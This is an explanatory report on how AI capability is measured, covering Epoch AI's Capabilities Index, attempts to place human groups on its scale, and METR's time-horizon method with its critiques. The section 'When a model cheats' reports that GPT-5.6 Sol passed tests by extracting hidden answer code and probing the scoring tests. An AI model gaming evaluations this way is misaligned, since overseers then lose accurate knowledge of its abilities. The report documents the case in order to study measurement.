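Forecasting with profiles also takes more work than extending one line. To predict when AI will be able to do an accountant's job, a forecaster would have to rate the job's demands and then project each relevant ability. If all the abilities kept rising together, this would give much the same answer as a single index. The extra work would be worthwhile if one necessary ability lagged behind, since that could delay the date by years while the average kept rising.

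## How is a capability index built, and what does one point mean?

The simplest way to summarise many benchmarks is to average their scores. Artificial Analysis, the company whose leaderboard Zhu used, does this in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on selected tests. However, replacing tests that have become too easy changes the average. Suppose a model scores 90% and 80% on an index's two benchmarks, for an average of 85%. If the company replaces the second benchmark with a harder one on which the model scores 10%, the average drops to 50%, although the model hasn't changed. Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index are therefore not comparable, and nobody can join them into one long trend.

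Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for such long trends. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, so old and new benchmarks can share a scale. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

### One curve for every benchmark

The index borrows its mathematics from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. An item is a single question. In the simplest models, the chance that a student answers it correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Many models add the question's discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. The ECI treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question and puts the model's percentage score in place of the chance of a right answer:

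score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b is the benchmark's discrimination. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α = 1, a model two units above that difficulty should score 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%, and a model one unit below it should score 27%.

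These numbers let us compare two models that have never taken the same benchmark. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 27% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is −1. Model B scores 88% on it, so its capability is 2. Model B also scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. If model C takes only the hard benchmark and scores 88%, its capability is 5, six units above model A's. In practice the slopes are also unknown, so one shared model is not enough to link two benchmarks.

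Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how much slopes can differ. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on the public scale (145.4), but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

### Fitting the scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores that a complete table would hold. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because such models do little to link one benchmark to another.

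The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to minimise the following sum, which Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* writes out for the index's original method:

Σ(predicted score − actual score)² + [0.1 / (M + 2B − 2)] × (Σα_b² + ΣD_b² + ΣC_m²),

where M is the number of models and B the number of benchmarks. The first part is ordinary least squares. The second, called regularization, is a small penalty for extreme values. Without it, a benchmark on which every model scored zero would have no sensible difficulty, since raising the estimate would always improve the fit a little. Even with the penalty, Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet done well.

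The scores don't determine where zero is on the scale or how big a unit is. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the differences between them, so the predictions stay the same. The predictions also stay the same if we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero point and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

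For the public index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One of the original units equals about 24 points on this scale. As with degrees Celsius, ratios between scores aren't meaningful, so GPT-5's higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for each model. OpenAI's o1-mini, for instance, has an ECI of 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. The two anchor models' values are fixed by definition, so they have no intervals, and every other model's interval describes the uncertainty in its position relative to those two.

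The precision of an estimate depends on which benchmarks were used to test the model. *A benchmark is a sensor* treats each benchmark as a measuring instrument whose sensitivity depends on its slope, its difficulty and the noise in its scores. Suppose scores on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI typically scatter by 10 percentage points around the curve when the expected score is 50%. That scatter corresponds to about 5 ECI points on WeirdML but only 2 on ARC-AGI. Near 0% or 100%, the curve is so flat that even a precise score gives little information about capability.

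A model's ECI can also change even if no one retests it, since each new result can shift the estimates for all models and benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in a 2025 table and 147 in a later one, after new data and the change of method. A forecaster should therefore take all the values in a trend from the same edition of the index.

### How well does one number predict scores?

Ho and colleagues compared the equation's predicted scores with the actual ones. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average R² was 0.71, meaning that the predictions accounted for 71% of the variation between models. On those with more than 40 scores, it was 0.81. Over the whole table, the typical error was about 10 percentage points. One number per model therefore describes most of the data, but a prediction based on it can easily be wrong about which of two similar models will do better on a given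 test.

Some of the equation's errors differ by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, the equation predicted too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, where models work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic had put more effort into coding and Google into images. They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found a second dimension that he named "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

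Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which show whether a model is specialised in one of these areas. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. But Epoch AI scales these indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so they can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at programming.

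### What a point is worth

To make ECI values more concrete, the table sets them beside scores on three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and the first three tiers of FrontierMath. Epoch AI published the data in 2025.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 117 | 70% | – | – |
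| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 140 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

As ECI rises from 130 to 140, the score on competition problems rises by 70 percentage points and the score on FrontierMath by 10. From 140 to 150, the score on competition problems rises by 10 percentage points and the score on FrontierMath by 14. The same gain in ECI can therefore take a model from failing to passing one test while hardly changing its score on another.

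The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so one point also represents a little under four weeks of recent progress. Ho and colleagues studied three families of Meta's Llama models, with the same training methods used within each family, and found that capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the computing used in training. Their average estimate implies that ten times as much computing adds about 0.39 of the original units, or 9 points. The estimates for the three families ranged from about 7 to 11 points, and each family had only four models.

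The comparison that forecasters use most is with the time horizon. Ho and colleagues took the 50% horizons that the research organisation METR had measured and fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon. They used about 60% of the models to fit the line and the rest to check it, and found an R² of 0.85. With C on the original scale, the line is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

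This gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 one of about 3 hours. Doubling the time horizon takes about 0.19 of the original units, or 4.5 points, close to the 5 points that Epoch AI quoted when it launched the index. The width of o1-mini's 90% interval therefore corresponds to about a factor of two in time horizon, not counting error in the line.

The index predicted horizons better than most single benchmarks. Among the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, while SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which means its predictions were worse than always guessing the average horizon. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a measured horizon, and a high R² is easy to get with so few.

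### Is a point the same amount everywhere?

How fast AI seems to be improving depends on which measure is charted. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24 points, while the time horizon predicted by the line between the two measures grew almost fiftyfold. A chart of the ECI can therefore show steady progress while a chart of time horizons shows explosive growth, even though both describe the same models in nearly the same order. Gregory Lewis, who distinguishes a score from the ability behind it, argues that there is no special reason to take either chart as the true shape of progress.

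He argues that the ECI's even units come from the curve its designers assumed. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 88% is worth 2 units under the logistic curve, and a rise from 88% to 98% is worth 1.9. If scores instead rose in a straight line until they hit 100%, the second step would be about a quarter as large as the first. When Ho and colleagues fitted this straight-line version to their data, it did as well as the logistic curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864, so the benchmark scores gave no reason to prefer either set of units.

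For models with many scores, the choice of curve makes less difference than this example suggests. A model that gets 98% on an old benchmark usually has middling scores on some newer ones, and the two curves nearly agree on middling scores. Lewis accepts that another reasonable curve would leave the broad picture much the same. He notes that ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. But a high correlation is weak evidence of even units, because ranks correlate this well with ECI and don't have them. If a company released ten small upgrades in place of one large one, its best model would climb ten places instead of one for the same improvement.

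A more serious difficulty is that the ECI assumes every benchmark has a logistic curve, differing only in position and steepness. Suppose four successive models have capabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. We could relabel them 1, 2, 4 and 8 and stretch each benchmark's curve to match. Every predicted score would stay the same, but steady progress would become accelerating progress. The ECI excludes the second set of labels only because the stretched curves would no longer be logistic.

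There is little reason to expect scores on all benchmarks to follow the same curve as models improve. On a test made half of school arithmetic and half of research problems, scores would rise to about 50%, stay there while models improved a great deal, and then rise again. Researchers could check how far real benchmarks depart from the common curve if they had scores for enough models on enough overlapping tests. The ECI has no scores for most combinations of model and benchmark, which makes this check difficult.

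Lewis adds that benchmark makers respond to the models they are testing. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks became better at separating similar models, the finer tests could appear in the index as larger gains. He suspects that something like this contributed to the apparent acceleration in 2024. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* considers whether distortions in individual tests would mostly cancel out in a huge collection. Unrelated distortions could, but a distortion common to most of the tests made in the same period would not.

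Ho and colleagues found that the choice among existing benchmarks had little effect on the overall trend. When they repeatedly dropped some benchmarks at random, the median estimate of yearly progress was 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 for the full set. This suggests that no single test has much influence on the trend, but every random subset came from the same pool, so it would share any bias common to those benchmarks.

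### Mokken, Elo and Rasch

One response is Mokken scaling, which drops the assumption of a common curve. It requires only that a more capable test-taker be at least as likely as a less capable one to answer each question correctly. Its assumptions are less likely to be false, but it only ranks models, so a forecaster couldn't use it to tell whether progress was faster this year than last.

The opposite response is to assume more, as chess players do. Under the Elo rating system, the chance that player A beats player B (counting a draw as half a win) is

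P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. As far as the equation holds, a point therefore has the same effect on the odds among beginners as among grandmasters. LMArena uses people's votes to rate AI models in much the same way. Such ratings depend on what the voters like, and Epoch AI leaves them out of the ECI because it needs scores between 0 and 1.

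The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised a model for exams with the same mathematical form, in which a question takes the place of the opponent. In his model, all questions have the same slope, so one unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer to any question by about 2.7. On the ECI, the multiplier varies by benchmark. Ten ECI points multiply the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

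If Epoch AI could assemble benchmarks with nearly equal slopes, it could fit a Rasch model and get a real interval scale. As Lewis noted, though, that scale would measure only success at answering benchmark questions. Elo ratings mostly avoid this problem because being good at chess is almost the same as winning at chess. Even so, the best programs win almost every game against people partly because they never blunder, and few people would call them thousands of times better at chess. The gap between answering questions correctly and being good at the subject is wider in mathematics. In the earlier example, the pupil who scored 6/10 has 2.25 times the odds of answering correctly compared with the pupil who scored 4/10, but that doesn't make the first pupil 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

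The ECI lies between the two models, and Lewis thinks it has the weaknesses of both. Its units depend on a doubtful assumption, and they still measure a general tendency to answer benchmark questions correctly.

In its *FAQ*, Epoch AI calls the scale linear and says that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It acknowledges that other things people care about, such as the time horizon, may not rise in step with the index. It also says that a change in the slope of the trend indicates faster or slower progress.

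People's reactions to new models provide a rough test of the first claim, but the only comparison available doesn't support it. Ho and colleagues estimated a step of about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, yet many people found the second step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the models released in between made it less striking, and warn that their data on GPT-3 are sparse. Both are plausible explanations for the mismatch.

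The better defence of the ECI is that it is roughly linear in the logarithms of training compute and time horizon, neither of which was used to fit it. A scale with badly uneven units would probably not have such a simple relation to both. These relations make the ECI convenient, but they do not make it a measure of amounts of ability. One could equally treat time horizon as the basic quantity and the ECI as its logarithm.

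Lewis's argument therefore defeats the claim that ten points are the same amount of capability at 100 and at 140. It is a much weaker objection to three common uses of the index: ranking models that took different tests, estimating a model's score on a benchmark it hasn't taken, and checking whether a new model is above or below the recent trend. Ranking requires only that the index put models in order, and the other two uses can be tested against new scores. A forecaster who extends the line to a distant value, such as 200, needs further evidence, because no existing benchmark shows what a model at that score could do.

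### Putting people on the scale

Human scores might provide some reference points. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, used results from published studies to add groups of people to Ho and colleagues' data, treating each group as if it were a model.

| People | Capability on the original scale | When the best models in the data reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average humans | 0.55 | late 2022 |
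| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | not reached |
| Top performers | 4.53 | not reached |

In this fit, domain experts tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5 scored 2.81, between a single expert and a committee.

The neat order depends on which benchmarks the lab included. It removed 8 of the 38, mostly tests of common sense and simple visual reasoning that people find easy and AI models have found hard. With all 38, average humans scored above the domain experts. No single order of difficulty fits both people and machines, and the ECI infers difficulty from how models perform. Average humans therefore got a lot of credit for puzzles that models failed, while the experts had mostly taken hard science exams.

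Most groups also had only two to four scores. The lab lists only two for top performers, 90% on MATH from a mathematics olympiad medallist and 90% on GeoBench from a leading player of that kind of game. These two people have unrelated talents, so 4.53 doesn't describe anyone's general ability. The lab warns that matching experts on such tests doesn't mean a model can replace them at work.

In 2026 the lab tried to solve the ordering problem by giving each test-taker four abilities instead of one. The expected score on a benchmark becomes

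g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d),

where g is the score from guessing, the θs are the four abilities, the a's show how much each ability counts on that benchmark, and d sets its difficulty. The lab named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks that a model carries out step by step), and legacy question answering (older tests that models have mostly mastered).

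This version predicted left-out scores much better than the single scale did, and gave a more believable comparison with people. The best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, and close to the skilled generalists on agentic capabilities. On fluid intelligence, they had probably passed average humans but not experts. People led on legacy question answering, but nobody had run the newest models on the tests that define it.

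The extra detail required extra assumptions. Only 6% of the lab's table had scores in it, and without these assumptions, repeated runs of the program found different sets of abilities. The lab therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and added a mild assumption that each new release in a family of models improves on the last. Scores can outweigh the second assumption, but where they are scarce, part of any upward trend comes from it. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on agentic capabilities, where people came out lower relative to the leading models.

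The equation also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, so a model with enough scientific knowledge could get a good predicted score on a task despite being poor at carrying out long plans. The lab tried a version in which a task requires all the relevant abilities at once, as many jobs do, but there were too few scores to get a stable solution.

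## What does a time horizon measure?

A time horizon describes an AI system's ability by how long people need for the tasks it can do. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In a 50% horizon of two hours, the two hours describe how hard the tasks are, not how long the system can work alone, because AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

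### From tasks to a number

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a program to sort data into classes. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result as pass or fail.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals to attempt it and timing them, typically over about four attempts. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For two people who took one hour and four hours, that is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. These people start without any background on the task, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who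 already knew the code might need far less time.

METR then gives the same instructions to an AI model, in a harness that lets it use a computer, and usually repeats each task six to eight times. Finally, it fits a curve to the passes and fails, giving less weight to each task that has many close relatives in the suite:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same logistic curve that the ECI uses, with the logarithm of human time in the role of difficulty. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, which the model reaches at a human time of

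h₈₀ = h / 4^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite of 170 tasks, according to a January 2026 note by Kwa on the measure's limits (METR, 2026). Its 80% horizon on that suite was 27 minutes. The first figure is 10.7 times the second, so 4^(1/β) = 10.7 and the slope β is about 0.58. Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by a third. The model has about a 72% chance of success at a one-hour task and a 43% chance at an eight-hour one. If β had been twice as large, the 50% horizon would have been the same, but the 80% horizon would have been about 1 hour 28 minutes.

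The 80% and 50% horizons come from the same curve, which has only two parameters. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve may flatten, which lowers the 80% horizon even if the model is no worse at short tasks. The method can't measure horizons at higher reliability levels. Opus 4.5's curve would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths.

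The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, rather than the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who reruns a failed task will therefore often get another failure.

### The horizons so far

METR (2026) moved to the larger suite in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in the fitting program that penalised steep curves. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The table lists the three sets of figures separately. The rounded values in the last column come mainly from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

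| Model | Release | Original suite | Larger suite, before correction | Larger suite, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | about 4 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | – | about 40 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 1 h | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | about 3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 4 h 53 min |
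| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | – | about 6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | – | 11 h 59 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | measured March 2026 | – | – | at least 16 h |

The choice of tasks affects the comparison between models as well as the individual values. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times GPT-4's on the original suite and 61 times on the larger one. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A forecaster who takes an early value from one suite and a late value from the other will mistake some of the difference between the suites for progress.

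The margins of error are also wide. For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, Lee reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR has called the measurement "extremely noisy". Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because their errors are partly shared. Even so, Kwa sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

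### Is a tenfold rise always the same size?

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Under that assumption, a tenfold increase in time always adds the same difficulty, whether from 3 minutes to 30 or from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with METR's results for 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with one that could bend but never fall, and fitted its shape to the data.

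In METR's suite, difficulty for AI is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 25-minute task is only slightly harder than a 3-minute one, so a model that becomes good enough for the 3-minute tasks needs only a little more improvement to do the 25-minute ones, and its horizon rises quickly. The tenfold rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires a much larger improvement.

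Nguyen and Fithian tested their flexible line on tasks left out of the fit, as Zhu did with AI models. They split the tasks into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They kept each of METR's 79 families of related tasks within a single group, because otherwise a method could do well on a task if it had been fitted to a near-copy.

They scored the predictions in four ways. One was the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, where lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the model succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. They combined each of the four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks, making twelve comparisons. Both of their new methods beat the straight-line method on all twelve. The straight-line method they used was a variant with a single slope for all models, which beat METR's usual method on eleven of the twelve.

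Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the finding hardly affects the latest horizons. But earlier in the chart, some of the apparent leap from minutes to half an hour came from the shape of the task suite. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than those in the suite. Horizons could jump from days to weeks after a small improvement in the models if difficulty levels off again, or stall if it rises steeply.

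### Too few long tasks

The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for the best models. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate. It had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and that none takes more than 30 hours. METR therefore calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. A model that passes nearly every task could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, because it fails too few tasks for METR to tell where its ability ends.

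In a March analysis, METR found that about 80% of single human attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Errors this large are likely to inflate the recorded lengths of the longest tasks. If twenty tasks really take six hours and the estimates vary widely, the tasks METR records as taking 15 hours will mostly be ones it overestimated. A rough adjustment for this lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR stresses that the right correction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

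Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. If someone gives up after ten hours, the task probably takes more than ten hours, but METR averages only the successes because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that including the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%.

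In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of its own peers. The choice of people matters because a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for someone of a certain skill. If METR had hired engineers who worked twice as fast on everything, every horizon in the table would be half as long, but the growth rate would be the same. A bias that grew with task length would be more serious, and hard to detect with so few measured times for long tasks.

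Results on very short tasks can also distort the horizon, and better results can even lower it. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, including some easy ones it had failed. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original failures had made the fitted curve slope gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Without them, the curve stayed high for short tasks and then dropped more steeply. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, which makes more sense given the better results.

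Opus 4.6's horizon was also 40% lower, at 7 hours 11 minutes, when METR used only the tasks it had kept private. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Almost all the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks that involve making a program faster or more accurate, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. METR suspects that the difference only reflects how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

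### When a model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three very different horizons from the same runs. The model often passed tasks by breaking their rules. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness.

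| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave them out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count them as successes | over 270 h | – |

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task without cheating, which nobody knows. Leaving these runs out removes all the results for several of the long tasks, and the interval then extends from less than two working days to more than five working years.

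Counting cheating as failure, the usual rule, is still the most useful for a forecaster, because an employer who asks for working software gets little from a program that only passes the tests by cheating. But the resulting 11.3 hours partly measures the model's tendency to follow instructions. METR notes that the wording of the task and the prompt may affect how often a model cheats. A later model could therefore get a longer horizon by cheating less, even if it is no more capable. METR judged Sol's capability from the model's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

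### Horizons outside software

Researchers can apply the same method to any tasks for which they have human times, and an AI's time horizon depends on the kind of task. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models see poorly. A model with a two-hour software horizon would have a horizon of only one to three minutes for such work. For making coffee in the real world, he estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting levels.

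In some fields, the time a task takes humans barely predicts whether AI can do it, so the horizon loses its meaning. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own results on understanding videos and a study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. When long tasks are only slightly harder for a model than short ones, a small improvement in its success rate changes its horizon a lot. Suppose a model's success rate on tasks as long as its 50% horizon rises to 55%. With Opus 4.5's slope, the horizon grows by about 40%, but with a slope of 0.1 it becomes more than seven times as long.

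On at least one set of tasks, price can't replace human time as a predictor of a model's success. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance software jobs whose real prices should roughly reflect the hours of work involved. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

Even within software and AI research, METR's suite contains only tasks that a program can mark. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities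 continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These two exercises are a small sample of work that requires judgement, and METR's staff were both the judges and the experts in the field. But designing an evaluation is a normal part of AI research, so the result is a good reason not to apply a time horizon measured on automatically marked tasks to a researcher's whole job.

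### Exponential time, linear ability?

In the table, horizons grow from minutes to many hours in about three years. This growth looks explosive, but Lewis, whose objections to the ECI's units appeared above, argues that much of it may come from how the time people need depends on a task's difficulty. As a task gets harder for someone, the time they need multiplies rather than growing by a fixed number of minutes. An adult may recall 7 × 8 in a second, but need weeks with textbooks to answer a doctoral exam question in mathematics.

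Suppose each extra unit of difficulty doubles the time a person needs, and a task of difficulty 5 takes 32 minutes. If successive AI models can handle difficulties of 5, 6, 7 and 8, their ability improves by the same amount each time, but their time horizons grow exponentially, from 32 minutes to 64, 128 and 256.

Lewis has some evidence for this picture. Psychologists find that the times people take to answer questions follow a roughly lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve, and that a more able person is faster by a roughly constant factor. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors at tasks from maintaining METR's code, but few people would call them ten times as intelligent. Lewis also shows that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to solving about six percentage points more of METR's tasks.

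Nguyen and Fithian's analysis supports the same conclusion. Their statistical model gives each AI system an ability score based on its odds of passing the tasks. These scores match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and better than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons do. The straight line on METR's logarithmic chart therefore also shows ability at METR's tasks rising steadily. This doesn't prove that ability really rises linearly, because its units come from the logistic curve, just as the ECI's do.

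Treating hours as amounts of capability has strange consequences. Opus 4.5's horizon was 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's was 719, so the upgrade between them would count as a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that this example is partly unfair, since the top of the scale is so noisy, but the same problem arises in any exponential series, because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

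The best argument for taking the hours in a time horizon literally is economic. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can complete an eight-hour task saves eight times as much paid work as one that completes a one-hour task. On this view, exponential growth in time horizons is exponential growth in the paid work a system can save per task, whatever it implies about intelligence.

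The value of AI doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to its horizon. For a programmer whose work consists entirely of separate one-hour tasks, a rise in the horizon from one hour to eight, with Opus 4.5's slope, raises the chance of success on each task from 50% to 77%, which is useful but far less than an eightfold gain. The gain is larger for someone whose tasks take days and can't be split up. Kwa adds that some work is only worth automating at success rates of 98% or more, and that a model which needs half as much help will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix. To turn a horizon into an estimate of saved labour, researchers need records of how long people spend writing prompts, waiting and checking the results.

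Lewis's argument is therefore convincing against the claim that AI has become exponentially more capable, but it does little to undermine using horizons to predict which tasks AI will be able to do. If the logarithm of the horizon keeps rising in a straight line, the horizon will reach a month of working time on the same date whether the axis is labelled "hours" or "ability". That forecast depends on whether human time continues to track difficulty for AI, and on whether a month-long task has a clear meaning. METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no collaboration, while most projects that take people months depend on colleagues. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works completely independently. He says there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involves going back and forth with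 a person.

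## Can these measures show that progress is speeding up?

A forecaster who extends a trend has to choose where it begins, and that choice has mattered a great deal since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the ECI rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after it, a speed-up that Epoch rounds to 90% in its headline. METR's January 2026 data show a similar change. The 50% time horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole series, which begins in 2019, but every 89 days from 2024 onwards.

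The horizon grows less than fourfold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. To reach a working month of 167 hours, the horizon would have to double 3.8 times, which would take until January 2027 at the faster rate and February 2028 at the slower one.

### Why the doubling time keeps moving

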